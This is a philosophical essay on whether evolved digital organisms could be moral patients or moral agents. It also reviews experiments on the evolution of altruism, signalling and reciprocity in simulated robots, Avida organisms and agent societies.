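A climber that eats the last food on its grid may starve its neighbours, but it would be odd to accuse it of greed. We think of many animals in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts on purpose, but it doesn't deserve blame, because moral requirements don't apply to bears. It would still be wrong to torture the bear for fun. The bear is a *moral patient*, a being to which others can owe something for its own sake, but it isn't a *moral agent*.

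On a common reading of Kant, we have direct duties only to rational beings, so only moral agents are moral patients. Many philosophers now reject this view because it leaves out animals. Once the two ideas are separated, a digital organism could in principle be a moral patient, a moral agent, both or neither.

### What creators may owe their organisms

Researchers who study digital evolution create millions of organisms and let nearly all of them die. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, argue that artificial life could come to deserve moral consideration, perhaps as much as humans do. They don't think its unfamiliar materials or its human origin rule this out. Creating it may even give us special obligations to it, like those of an owner to a pet or a parent to a child.

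The argument for these obligations is that someone who designs an organism and its world has at least some control over how its life goes, and is therefore arguably responsible for its well-being, if it is capable of well-being. A sculptor, by contrast, has complete control over a statue but owes it nothing, because nothing can be good or bad for a statue. Making something may increase what we owe it, but can't give it the status of a moral patient.

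Witkowski and Schwitzgebel distinguish three approaches to what gives a being moral status. Utilitarians look for a capacity for pleasure or suffering, deontologists look for intrinsic value, and others ask whether the being can flourish. We have no good reason to think that anything in Tierra suffers, so a utilitarian needn't object when its reaper deletes programs. Flourishing is easier to find. Sunlight and water seem to be good for a plant even if it feels nothing, and some philosophers give plants moral weight for this reason. A simulated climber whose code decays without food seems to be in much the same position. However, most of us give plants' interests very little weight, for example when we mow grass.

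### A definition without minds

Accounts of moral agency are easier to compare if we apply them all to one organism. The *sharer*, hypothetical like the climber, is an organism that needs energy to repair and copy its code. In its world, any organism that is running out of energy gives off a signal. When the sharer detects a neighbour's signal, it passes on some of its own energy. It also records how each neighbour responded when the sharer was running out. It gives more to neighbours that helped and stops giving to those that didn't. This routine evolved under endogenous selection, without anyone writing it, because organisms that had it left more copies. It is simple enough that present systems could plausibly evolve something like it.

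Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed the best-known permissive account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They begin with three conditions for being an agent at all, which Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes in full:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its own state without this being a direct response to an interaction.
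- Adaptability: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders give the gravitational force between two bodies as an example of interaction, so almost anything meets their interactivity condition. The sharer meets it whenever it gives or receives energy. It is also autonomous in their sense, because it starts copying itself when its energy counter is high enough, without an outside prompt.

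Whether the sharer is adaptable depends on the level of description, which in this account the observer must choose before asking whether something is an agent. Its rule for giving changes with experience if we describe only its dealings with its neighbours, but if we describe its code, it always follows the same rule of looking up the record and then deciding. Floridi and Sanders add that a system that stores its rules as part of its own state is adaptable whenever it meets the other two conditions. A Tierran creature's rules are its code, which is stored in memory it can write to, so the creature seems to qualify as adaptable even at the level of code.

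To be a moral agent, an artificial agent must also be capable of acts that cause moral good or evil. It doesn't need to intend them, feel anything about them or know right from wrong. But a digital organism that helps its neighbours survive does moral good only if their survival matters morally, and it may not matter if no digital organism is a moral patient.

A researcher could connect the grid to an aquarium so that an air pump runs for a few seconds whenever the sharer gives away energy. The sharer would then keep fish alive, which is presumably a moral good, though nothing in the sharer would have changed. On this account, today's digital organisms could therefore become moral agents as soon as somebody made their actions affect something that matters.

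In *Ethics and Artificial Life*, Sullins (2005) expects artificial life research to contribute to ethics by modelling moral systems and by helping to create artificial moral agents. He also discusses the field's most challenging hypothesis, that life is a certain set of computable functions that any medium could duplicate, and expects strong evidence for it from "wet" artificial life, which uses biological material. If the hypothesis is true, some digital organisms could be alive. But most living things aren't moral agents, so we would still need to know which further functions, if any, make an organism one.

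### Responding to moral reasons

Gudmunsen builds on Floridi and Sanders' conditions for agency and on Christian List and Philip Pettit's definition, which requires an agent to have something like beliefs and desires. The table applies the resulting seven conditions to the sharer.

| Condition for agency | The sharer |
|---|---|
| It is part of an environment and has effects on it | Meets: it supplies neighbours with energy |
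| It and the environment can act on each other | Meets: it both gives and receives energy |
| It can change state without direct response to an interaction | Meets: its energy counter can trigger copying |
| Its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state | Meets, if we don't describe its code |
| It has states that represent how things are | Meets: it records what each neighbour did |
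| It has states that specify how things should be | Disputed: the counter works somewhat like a desire for energy |
| It intervenes when things are not as they should be | Disputed, because it depends on what the sharer wants |

Gudmunsen would probably say that the sharer meets both disputed conditions. His definition requires beliefs and desires only in a loose, metaphorical sense, and he counts word processors and robot vacuum cleaners as agents. Elsewhere in the thesis he argues, as a functionalist, that artificial systems literally have beliefs and desires.

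His conditions for moral agency are much harder to meet. In addition to being an agent, a moral agent must have:

- the capacity to respond adequately to moral reasons
- the capacity to be responsible for a sufficiently wide range of actions

Moral reasons typically concern the interests of others. If you help a man out of concern for him, you are responding to a moral reason, but if you help him so that he will stop asking, you aren't. The sharer's behaviour fits both descriptions, since giving energy to a neighbour keeps it alive and also stops its signal.

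The sharer's inability to explain itself doesn't count against it. Gudmunsen imagines a person who cannot speak and has no concept of the reasons she responds to, but whose sympathy or skill at imitating others reliably leads her to respond to them. He thinks this is enough. But the sharer responds to too few reasons. Gudmunsen suggests that a moral agent should respond to moral reasons about as well as a typical human. He accepts that some philosophers would set the standard lower, but he rules out an agent that can respond to only one reason or a very limited set. At best, the sharer responds to hunger, and it couldn't respond to a promise or to the fact that it was standing in a neighbour's way.

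Responsibility usually requires control over what one does and some ability to foresee the consequences. Gudmunsen also argues that control can depend on how an agent came to have its motives, which is a question about authorship. Control and foresight are capacities, so a moral agent need not use them. A man who ignores every moral reason is still a moral agent, and so was Prometheus when he was chained to his rock. Gudmunsen says a cleaning robot might reasonably be responsible for cleaning the floor but not for much else. Similarly, the sharer might be responsible for its gifts but not for much else. Gudmunsen concludes that no artificial agent is yet a moral agent, although evolution might one day produce one.

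### Is the sharer a counterexample?

Few people would call the sharer a moral agent, even with the air pump attached, which seems to count against Floridi and Sanders's definition. Gudmunsen, however, warns against fitting a definition to our intuitions about cases. Botanists were right to classify the tomato as a fruit, even though shoppers considered it a vegetable, because their theory explained so much. A theory that classified meat as a fruit would need to explain much more. Gudmunsen keeps two intuitions, that ordinary adults are moral agents and that a non-human could be one, and Floridi and Sanders can accept both. The remaining question is whether their definition explains enough to justify classifying the sharer as a moral agent.

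The main attraction of Floridi and Sanders's account is that it separates accountability from responsibility. For them, an agent is accountable for good or evil if it is the source, but responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. They can therefore call the sharer a moral agent without praising or blaming it. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects this separation. She argues that morality is essentially about evaluation, so we must be able to praise or blame anyone we can identify as a moral agent.

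Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, makes room for a position in between by distinguishing *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, whom we can also hold responsible. One might say that an eight-year-old boy who breaks a promise does something wrong but isn't yet fully responsible for it. The distinction doesn't make the sharer a moral agent, though, because Semler requires capacities such as moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons, and judges that existing AI systems are far from meeting the requirements for either kind.

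The aquarium seems to me a more serious problem for Floridi and Sanders than the verdict on the sharer. If the sharer must be able to affect a moral patient, it becomes a moral agent when somebody plugs in the pump and stops being one when somebody unplugs it. If it is enough that someone *could* connect it to a pump, almost any program that meets the three conditions for agency is already a moral agent. Either way, the word "moral" doesn't describe anything about the organism itself.

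The definition is still useful for identifying adaptable sources of good and harm, which we need to do if something is going wrong and we want to stop it. But we can't use it to determine whether a digital organism's acts could be right or wrong, or whether anyone could hold the organism responsible for them.

### Goals and values of its own

Formosa and colleagues place another kind of agency between the basic and the moral. A basic agent pursues goals and adapts to its surroundings, as a bacterium does. An *autonomous agent* can also:

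- set, change and rank its own goals
- choose from an adequate range of worthwhile options
- examine the values that guide its choices and revise them

An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz illustrates the second ability. A man stuck in a pit can drink a drop of water now or save it for later. He has a choice, but it is so small that we wouldn't say he was directing his own life. The sharer isn't much better off, since it can only decide whether to give energy to a neighbour, and how much.

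Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore deny that current AI systems are even basic agents, mainly because designers fix the systems' objectives in advance. This argument, like Jaeger's similar claim about algorithms, doesn't apply well to organisms that evolved under endogenous selection. The sharer can stop helping a particular neighbour, but it isn't autonomous because it can't consider whether an old refusal is a good enough reason to let that neighbour die.

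They think that a system without consciousness might still have a limited form of moral agency if it could identify moral considerations, weigh them against one another and act on the result in many new situations. Like Gudmunsen, they think the range of situations matters. A toaster that switched on a warning light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people would be acting from an ethical principle, but it could do too little else to count as a moral agent. They also admit that a system without consciousness might only appear to deliberate.

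### The case for requiring consciousness

What they call the standard view comes from the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma, who requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. For Himma, this knowledge involves four abilities:

- understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as the principle that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to deserve it
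- recognising the facts that make a principle relevant, for instance that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head
- applying the principle correctly in clear cases

The sharer has none of these. Himma adds that all of them seem to presuppose consciousness, since praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* examines an "organic view" that goes further. It holds that moral agents need a kind of rationality that involves empathy, that empathy needs sentience (the capacity to feel), and that sentience needs a body that maintains itself biologically. Torrance allows that the view may be wrong, but if it is right, no organism made of code can be a moral agent.

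Véliz gives the fullest argument for requiring sentience. It concerns moral zombies, imaginary beings that act exactly as we do, give to charity and betray their friends, but feel nothing. Her argument has four premises:

- A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
- Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
- Only a being that can feel can value things.
- Moral zombies cannot feel.

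Moral zombies therefore aren't moral agents, however well they behave. Suppose that a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says that this hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. She allows that we can respond to kinds of pain we haven't felt. Someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman in labour, because he knows what pain is like.

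Véliz is mainly concerned with algorithms, which she thinks respond at best to stand-ins for moral reasons. A program that avoids making people cry will usually avoid hurting them, but it will also refuse to vaccinate children. The sharer also responds to a stand-in. It has only the signal to go on, so it feeds a healthy organism that gives off the signal. A kind person can also be fooled by a false appeal, but she can find out that nobody needed her help and see that the reason for giving was never there.

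She also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, designers will escape blame for the harm their algorithms do. This is a good reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it has no bearing on whether a being without feelings could be one.

The premise that only a being that can feel can value things needs the most support. Gudmunsen objects that appealing to zombies can't support it. In his view, people judge that a zombie isn't a moral agent because they already believe that moral agency requires consciousness, so the judgement isn't evidence for the belief. But Véliz also argues that a being with no feelings has nothing to motivate it, and that its "values" could only be items on a list with numbers attached.

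### Judging without knowing who is conscious

Some philosophers think that moral agency can't require consciousness, because we manage to decide who is a moral agent without finding out who is conscious. Mark Coeckelbergh, for example, says that we blame people on the basis of how they appear to us, not what is really going on in their minds. Gudmunsen sets out the argument in steps:

- We don't know whether other agents are conscious.
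- If we don't know this, our judgements about who is a moral agent can't be sensitive to who is conscious.
- If our judgements aren't sensitive to it, consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency.

Most of us would reject the first step. A woman who knows that she is conscious can see that other people resemble her in their bodies, brains and evolutionary history, and it would be very strange if she were the only conscious one. Gudmunsen agrees that, by any reasonable standard, the woman knows that other people are conscious too.

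The last step is also open to attack, because a condition can hold even when nobody can check it. The philosopher Leonard Dung, writing about moral patients, points out that water would still be H2O if we couldn't test the chemistry of most samples. Gudmunsen replies by imagining an Earth where half of the liquid people call "water" is H2O, half is another compound, and nobody can ever tell them apart. He thinks it makes more sense to say that their word covers both liquids than that half of what they call water isn't water. By the same reasoning, "moral agent" couldn't refer only to conscious beings if we could never know who else was conscious.

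But he has already accepted that we know other people are conscious, so he limits the argument to non-humans. He says we don't know whether non-humans are conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency for them. He thinks it would be unfair to require something of them that we can check only in humans. He also mentions an argument by Peter Carruthers and David Papineau that our concept of consciousness fits two properties equally well, one about how a mind is organised and the other specific to brains like ours. Humans have both, but if an evolved digital organism had only the right organisation, there might be no fact about whether it was conscious.

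Gudmunsen's narrower argument seems to prove too much. If it worked, we could also argue that suffering in crabs doesn't require consciousness, because we don't know whether crabs are conscious. Yet people worry about boiling crabs because the crabs might feel it. We learned what suffering is from human cases, and we can ask whether crabs suffer even if we never find out. "Moral agent" could work the same way. Gudmunsen could answer that suffering is a feeling by definition, whereas moral agency isn't. That may be so, but he would need a separate argument that moral agency doesn't involve feeling, because this doesn't follow from our ignorance about crabs.

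### Moral agents that contain no consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that there could be moral agents that contain no consciousness at all, which is the kind of argument Gudmunsen needs. This goes further than the view, held by some philosophers, that companies are moral agents that aren't conscious, because companies have conscious members. Semler takes four demanding capacities and argues that a being could have each of them without feeling anything. She does this without lowering the standard for moral agency, and calls the accounts of Floridi and Sanders and of Sullins highly revisionary.

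One requirement of moral agency is the capacity to act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler points out that believing Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, though the belief can lead someone to take her passport to Zurich. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either.

Another requirement is having moral concepts, and pain is the hardest case. A being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept. But it could still know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

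Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts, which Semler illustrates partly with the example of Aleks, a man choosing his way home. The quick way would injure a bystander, and the slow way would injure nobody. Aleks has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick way, and be able to change his decision because of it. Semler sees no need for a feeling at any of these points. Aleks has to get the information and use it, but it doesn't matter how he gets it. On this account, the zombie that moves off the woman's foot responds to her reason if it counts her pain as a reason against standing there.

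The last capacity is moral understanding, which involves following and giving explanations of why something is wrong and applying them to similar cases. Semler observes that people understand many things they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. We can also understand that making an octopus suffer is wrong, even if we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

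These examples are limited because everyone in them is conscious. Véliz requires only that a moral agent know what some pleasure and pain are like, and all of us do. The octopus example may support her, since perhaps we can see that its suffering matters only if we have suffered ourselves. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she thinks her opponents must explain what experiencing pain adds to knowing that pain is bad.

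They could answer that we discover that pain is bad by feeling it, and that a being that had never felt pain would be taking our word for it. Semler could accept this and still deny that it matters, because people act well on moral beliefs learned from others. The two sides would then disagree about whether a moral agent can take even its most basic values on trust.

Semler and Véliz also disagree about motivation. Véliz cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack guilt and sympathy, as evidence that reasoning without moral emotion isn't enough for moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, or that other defects in their self-control may explain why they aren't moral agents. She adds that a being without consciousness could still want others to do well. It might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since getting what it wanted for itself would bring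 it no pleasure.

The sharer is still not a moral agent, because it has no concept of wrongness, can't weigh one moral reason against another and doesn't understand why its neighbour's hunger matters. Semler and Véliz could agree on this. Their disagreement would matter only if the sharer had a descendant with these abilities.

### Agents that are not patients

If Semler is right, such a descendant could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. According to Formosa and colleagues, Floridi and Sanders dismissed this combination as "utterly unrealistic", because nothing else could affect an agent that wasn't also a patient. But if a moral patient must have interests, an agent could be affected by other things without being a patient, just as rain affects a statue, which has no interests.

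Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore suggest that a moral patient must be conscious of whether its interests are being met or frustrated, but need not feel pleasure or pain. Their example is a Vulcan that has no such feelings but is still aware when its interests are frustrated. On this view, a digital organism that weighed the interests of others but was aware of nothing would have duties to us, but we would have none to it. They offer this as a possibility worth exploring, and admit that the link between consciousness and being a moral patient needs more defence than they give it. If the ability to flourish is enough to make something a moral patient, even without consciousness, we would owe the organism at least as much as we owe a plant.

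## What experiments on evolved cooperation have found

The sharer passes energy to hungry neighbours, which looks generous. *Biological altruism* is behaviour that reduces the helper's own reproduction and increases another's, so whether sharing qualifies depends on how it affects the number of offspring that the sharer and its neighbours leave. An altruistic motive is a concern for someone else's good, and either can occur without the other. A worker bee that dies defending its hive is a biological altruist whether or not it cares about anything. A woman of seventy who gives a kidney to a stranger out of kindness has an altruistic motive, but the gift doesn't reduce the number of offspring she leaves.

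The sharer may not be a biological altruist, because it stops giving to neighbours that don't help in return and so may get back more energy over its lifetime than it gives away. Experiments on digital organisms measure how much a helper gives up and how often helping happens. Whether any of this behaviour responds to moral reasons is a separate question.

### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection might seem bound to eliminate altruists, since they have fewer offspring than they would if they kept their help to themselves. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 why this need not happen. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help a relative is often helping a copy of itself. According to Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when:

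r × b > c

The cost, c, is the number of offspring the helper loses, and the benefit, b, is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more alike the two are genetically than random members of the population. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings.

Suppose each act of help leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. If carriers of a rare helping gene help their full siblings 100 times, they lose 100 offspring. About half of the siblings carry the gene too, and those siblings gain 150 offspring, so the gene spreads. With half-siblings, only about a quarter of the recipients carry the gene. Those carriers gain 75 offspring, fewer than the 100 lost, so the gene dies out. In this example, the gene spreads only if relatedness is above one third.

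Biologists have found the rule hard to test quantitatively because they can rarely measure how much helping harms the helper and benefits the recipient, even in bacteria. In a simulation, the experimenter can set both amounts.

### Robots that share their food

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena with eight items of food. A robot earned a reward by pushing an item to the white wall. It could keep the reward, worth c, or give it up so that the other seven robots divided a reward of b equally.

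A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot, and each connection had its own gene. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot shared. All the genes started with random values, so the robots had to evolve both foraging and any tendency to share. The researchers supplied the option of sharing, the values of b and c, and the relatedness within each group. To get a relatedness of about 0.5, for example, they gave six of the eight robots the same genome and each of the other two a unique one.

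A robot's chance of reproducing depended on the rewards it kept and the rewards it received from others. It got no credit for helping its relatives. Waibel and his co-authors tested five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and ran 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations under each combination. In every case, sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping. The average level of sharing then stayed near its starting value of one half, but drift made the level differ widely between populations.

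These results are impressive because the experiment violated some of the assumptions behind the rule. The usual derivation assumes that mutations have small effects, but in one treatment about 40% of the tested mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. However, the design ensured that another assumption held, that the cost and benefit of sharing didn't depend on how many other robots shared. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a rule with fixed values of b and c works when these values vary with the number of sharers, as they often do in nature.

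Biologists also disagree about inclusive fitness, the central idea of the theory behind the rule. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) responds to claims in recent papers that the idea can't explain the extreme altruism of social insects and that textbooks should replace it. It concludes that the supposed problems rest on misunderstandings. Whichever side is right, Waibel and colleagues showed that altruism can evolve without sophisticated mental abilities or a gene devoted to it.

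### Whom Avida organisms help

Kinship is only a rough guide to which organisms carry copies of a gene, since a parent may not pass the gene to a particular child. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) used Avida to test whether selection would favour a more accurate guide if one were available. They added instructions that made an organism donate energy to a neighbour. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, and they counted up to 100 donations per organism. The ancestor had none of these instructions, so an organism could acquire them only by mutation or from a parent.

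In the first experiment, organisms could have one instruction that donated to a parent or offspring, one that donated to a random neighbour, and a neutral one that did nothing. In the final populations of 50 trials, organisms donated to kin nearly 100 times each on average and executed the neutral instruction far less often. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the kin instruction, organisms executed the random donation less often than the neutral instruction, which shows that selection acted against indiscriminate giving.

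The next experiment added an instruction that donated only to neighbours whose 100-instruction genomes differed from the donor's by fewer than 15 mutations. This test is stricter than kinship, because about 35% of the donations to kin in the first experiment had gone to organisms that exceeded this limit. Organisms now made about 90 donations to similar neighbours and fewer than 10 to kin.

The altruistic gene itself would be the most accurate guide to which neighbours to help. Biologists call a gene a *green beard* if it gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the mark. In the Avida version, an organism donated only to neighbours that had the green-beard instruction and had executed it at least once. Donating to similar neighbours still outcompeted this instruction, although the researchers had expected the opposite. An organism needed to donate only once to qualify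 for help from every other green beard, so selection favoured those that donated once and then collected as many donations as they could.

To check this explanation, Clune and colleagues raised the number of donations that an organism had to make to qualify. With thresholds of 25, 50 and 100, donations rose to about the threshold and hardly any further. Green beards did outcompete kinship and similarity when the threshold was 100, and also when organisms donated only to others that gave exactly as often as they did. In the latter case, donor and recipient differed by about 53 mutations on average, so organisms were giving almost all they could to neighbours that shared little with them except the instruction.

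The software compared the genomes and found a suitable recipient, so the organisms didn't evolve any means of recognising relatives or genes. Mutation and selection determined which instructions the organisms used and how often. The software also counted a donation when no suitable neighbour was present and no energy was transferred, so the figures measure a tendency to give rather than the help that neighbours received. The results still support the conclusion that selection favours the most accurate guide available, provided that it also takes account of how much others give, but they don't show that such a guide would evolve. Clune and his co-authors thought the version with matching amounts unlikely in nature, because one gene would have to do so much, but simpler green beards exist, and *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* describes a recent case.

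*Suicidal selection* reports that programmed cell death, an altruistic act in which an organism kills itself and others benefit, can evolve in Avida through kin selection alone. The experiments ran for about 2,000 generations, with 30 populations for each treatment. The definition of kin matters here too. A definition that is too broad lets organisms without the suicide gene benefit, while one that is too narrow excludes mutants that carry the gene.

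### Signals that help and signals that mislead

Selection can also act on what organisms reveal to one another. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues placed ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources emitted red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. They could emit blue light without penalty and see blue light from others. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food might lose its place.

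The researchers compared colonies of clones with colonies of unrelated robots. For each type, they selected either the best individuals or robots from the best colonies. They ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the four combinations. Useful signalling evolved in three of the combinations, and those colonies gathered more than colonies with disabled lights. Among clones selected by colony, 12 populations evolved to signal near the food and eight near the poison. Signalling near the food worked better, but no population switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response would have made performance worse at first.

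Unrelated robots selected as individuals were the exception. They tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations other robots were attracted to the light. Their colonies did worse than colonies that couldn't signal. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots emitted light at random. Because robots gathered at the food, there was more light there, and selection favoured robots that were attracted to light. Once robots followed the light, selection could favour those that lit up away from the food.

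Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied the same situation in more detail. They used 100 groups of ten unrelated robots, and the best 20% of individuals supplied the genomes for each new generation. A robot's genome specified 33 connections from its sensors to its wheels and light. To measure how much the blue light revealed, the researchers divided a robot's view into quarters, ranked them from brightest to darkest, and recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are those frequencies, the information is:

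- H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)
- I = (ln 4 − H) ÷ ln 4

The information measure, I, is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 when brightness always reveals which quarter it is in. If the food is in the brightest quarter 50% of the time, in each of the next two brightest 20%, and in the darkest 10%, I is about 0.12. The evolving robots' average peaked at about this value in generation 16, then fell sharply over the next 30 generations as they evolved to emit less light near the food. By the end, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light there.

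The information never fell to zero, though, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light. The advantage of staying dark depends on whether others follow the light. As the light became less informative, selection for following it weakened, and so did selection for staying dark. About 11% of the robots still lit up more than half the time they were near the food. In a further experiment with a lower mutation rate, the robots signalled about a third less near the food, but the information stayed about the same because more of them were gathered there.

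Selection can produce misleading signals without any intention to mislead, just as it can produce helpful behaviour without kindness. The individual robots in these experiments didn't learn anything. Those that Mitri and colleagues evolved had sensors connected directly to their wheels and lights, with nothing in between that could represent what another robot believed. *After 150 years of watching* calls the behaviour in the 2007 experiment functionally deceptive and concludes that functional deception can arise at low levels of complexity. It suggests that comparisons between species should look instead at how complex the deception is and whether it works in many contexts.

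### When cooperation does not pay

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game for studying cooperation, a population of cooperators does better than a population of cheats, but this does not guarantee that an evolving population will eventually become cooperative.

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose that a large population is well mixed, so that everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, that each pair plays once, and that points determine how many offspring a player leaves. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, the average scores are:

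- Cooperators: 3p
- Defectors: 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defectors always score more than cooperators on average, by 1 + p points, where p is the share of the population that cooperates. When half the population cooperates, for example, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3. Selection therefore eliminates cooperation, even though everyone would get 3 points if all cooperated and only 1 if all defected. Whether cooperation or defection is adaptive depends on the payoffs and on how players meet, and game theory is a way to calculate which does better.

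Relatedness changes the result by changing who meets whom. Suppose that a player meets a copy of itself with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The cooperators' lead is then:

3r − 1 − p(1 − r)

Cooperators always do better than defectors if r is above one half, and always do worse if r is below one third. Between those values, cooperation spreads when it is rare but cannot take over, so the population settles at a mixture. At r = 0.4, one third of the population cooperates. Waibel and his colleagues' robots had only one threshold because sharing always took a fixed amount from the robot that shared and gave a fixed amount to the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two because defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

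### Repeated games and the problem of getting started

Cooperation can also succeed when the same players meet repeatedly. Tit for Tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then does whatever its partner did in the previous round. Over ten rounds, two players using it get 30 points each, while two players who always defect get 10 each. When a Tit for Tat player meets one who always defects, the first gets 9 points and the second gets 14. If everyone else always defects, Tit for Tat does better on average than defection when more than 1 in 17 players use it. Below that share, its users meet each other too rarely to make up for getting 9 points against a defector, where another defector would get 10.

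This suggests that reciprocity, once established, should be stable and common. But few species other than humans show it. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, investigated why using simulated robots that foraged in pairs. Occasionally a robot got stuck. It would eventually break free on its own, but it did so five times faster if its partner came close and waited, which left the partner less time to forage.

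In the first runs, the robots had no memory. Robots paired with their clones evolved to seek out stuck partners, and helped about four times as often as when they couldn't see their partner and helped only by chance. Robots with unrelated partners evolved to avoid them. André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots an input that recorded how often their partner had helped. This was all the information the robots needed to reciprocate, but none of ten separate populations had evolved reciprocity after 2,000 generations.

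To check that the robots were capable of reciprocity, the researchers bred a "Reciprocator" by rewarding robots directly for helping only helpful partners. Reciprocators did well once there were enough of them, and when the researchers added about one per generation to an evolving population, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. But reciprocity was hard to evolve from selfishness. The researchers bred 62 efficient reciprocators to be as similar as possible to a selfish robot, and the closest still differed from it at 15 points in the genome. The early mutants that helped conditionally were bad at it. Some followed their partners around without eating, while others collided with their partners and couldn't get away.

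EQU evolved in Avida when simpler functions earned rewards along the way. Half-formed reciprocity brings no benefit unless others already reciprocate, so selection cannot improve it gradually. Starting with robots that helped everyone didn't solve the problem, because unrelated robots stopped helping before they could evolve to help selectively. André and Nolfi suggest that reciprocity could still evolve from help that is a by-product of something self-serving, if that help is worth more when others also help, but they did not test this. The sharer also reciprocates, so it would face the same problem. Its routine may be much harder to evolve from a selfish ancestor than its simple description suggests.

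### A society of thieves

Reputation lets organisms respond to how others have behaved, even others they have never met. Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, tested reputation along with family ties and memory. They placed 200 simple agents on a grid of 900 cells. Each agent lost 10 units of health per round, regained health by eating, and died when its health ran out or it reached an age of 100 rounds. Agents that were old and healthy enough could mate. No score determined which agents reproduced, so selection was mostly endogenous.

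Each agent inherited five to seven rules such as "if the nearest agent is young and I am weak, steal". Both the conditions in the rules and the actions they led to could evolve. The researchers supplied four possible actions: wandering, foraging, stealing 25 units of health, and sharing a quarter of the agent's own health. The table gives average percentages of actions in the last 5,000 of 20,000 rounds, over 20 societies of each kind. Wandering makes up the rest.

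| Society | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| Weak children, with a built-in parental instinct | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Weak children, no stealing, 900 agents at the start | 82.1 | Not possible | 15.5 |
| Memory of past dealings | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| Reputation based on all gifts and thefts | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Reputation: one gift makes an agent friendly for life | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
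| Reputation: one theft makes an agent hostile for life | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

In the family runs, parents could identify their children, and young children were too weak to feed themselves. All 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. Adding an instinct to feed children when no other rule applied saved the societies, but it left little reason for sharing to evolve. The table doesn't count sharing by instinct. Substantial sharing appeared only after the researchers removed both the instinct and the option of stealing, and filled every cell of the grid with agents at the start. Even then, only 20 of 2,000 societies survived. The 15.5% figure describes only those survivors, so it is weak evidence of how easily sharing evolves. They may have survived largely because of lucky starting rules.

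Hamilton's rule helps explain why sharing was so rare. A gift in this model moves health from one agent to another without creating any. If health is worth the same to both, the benefit equals the cost (b = c), and the rule requires a relatedness greater than 1, which is impossible. Sharing can spread through kinship only if the recipient needs the health more than the giver does, as starving children did. In Avida, by contrast, a recipient gained ten times what the donor lost, and Clune and his co-authors got the same results only when the benefit was at least about three times the cost.

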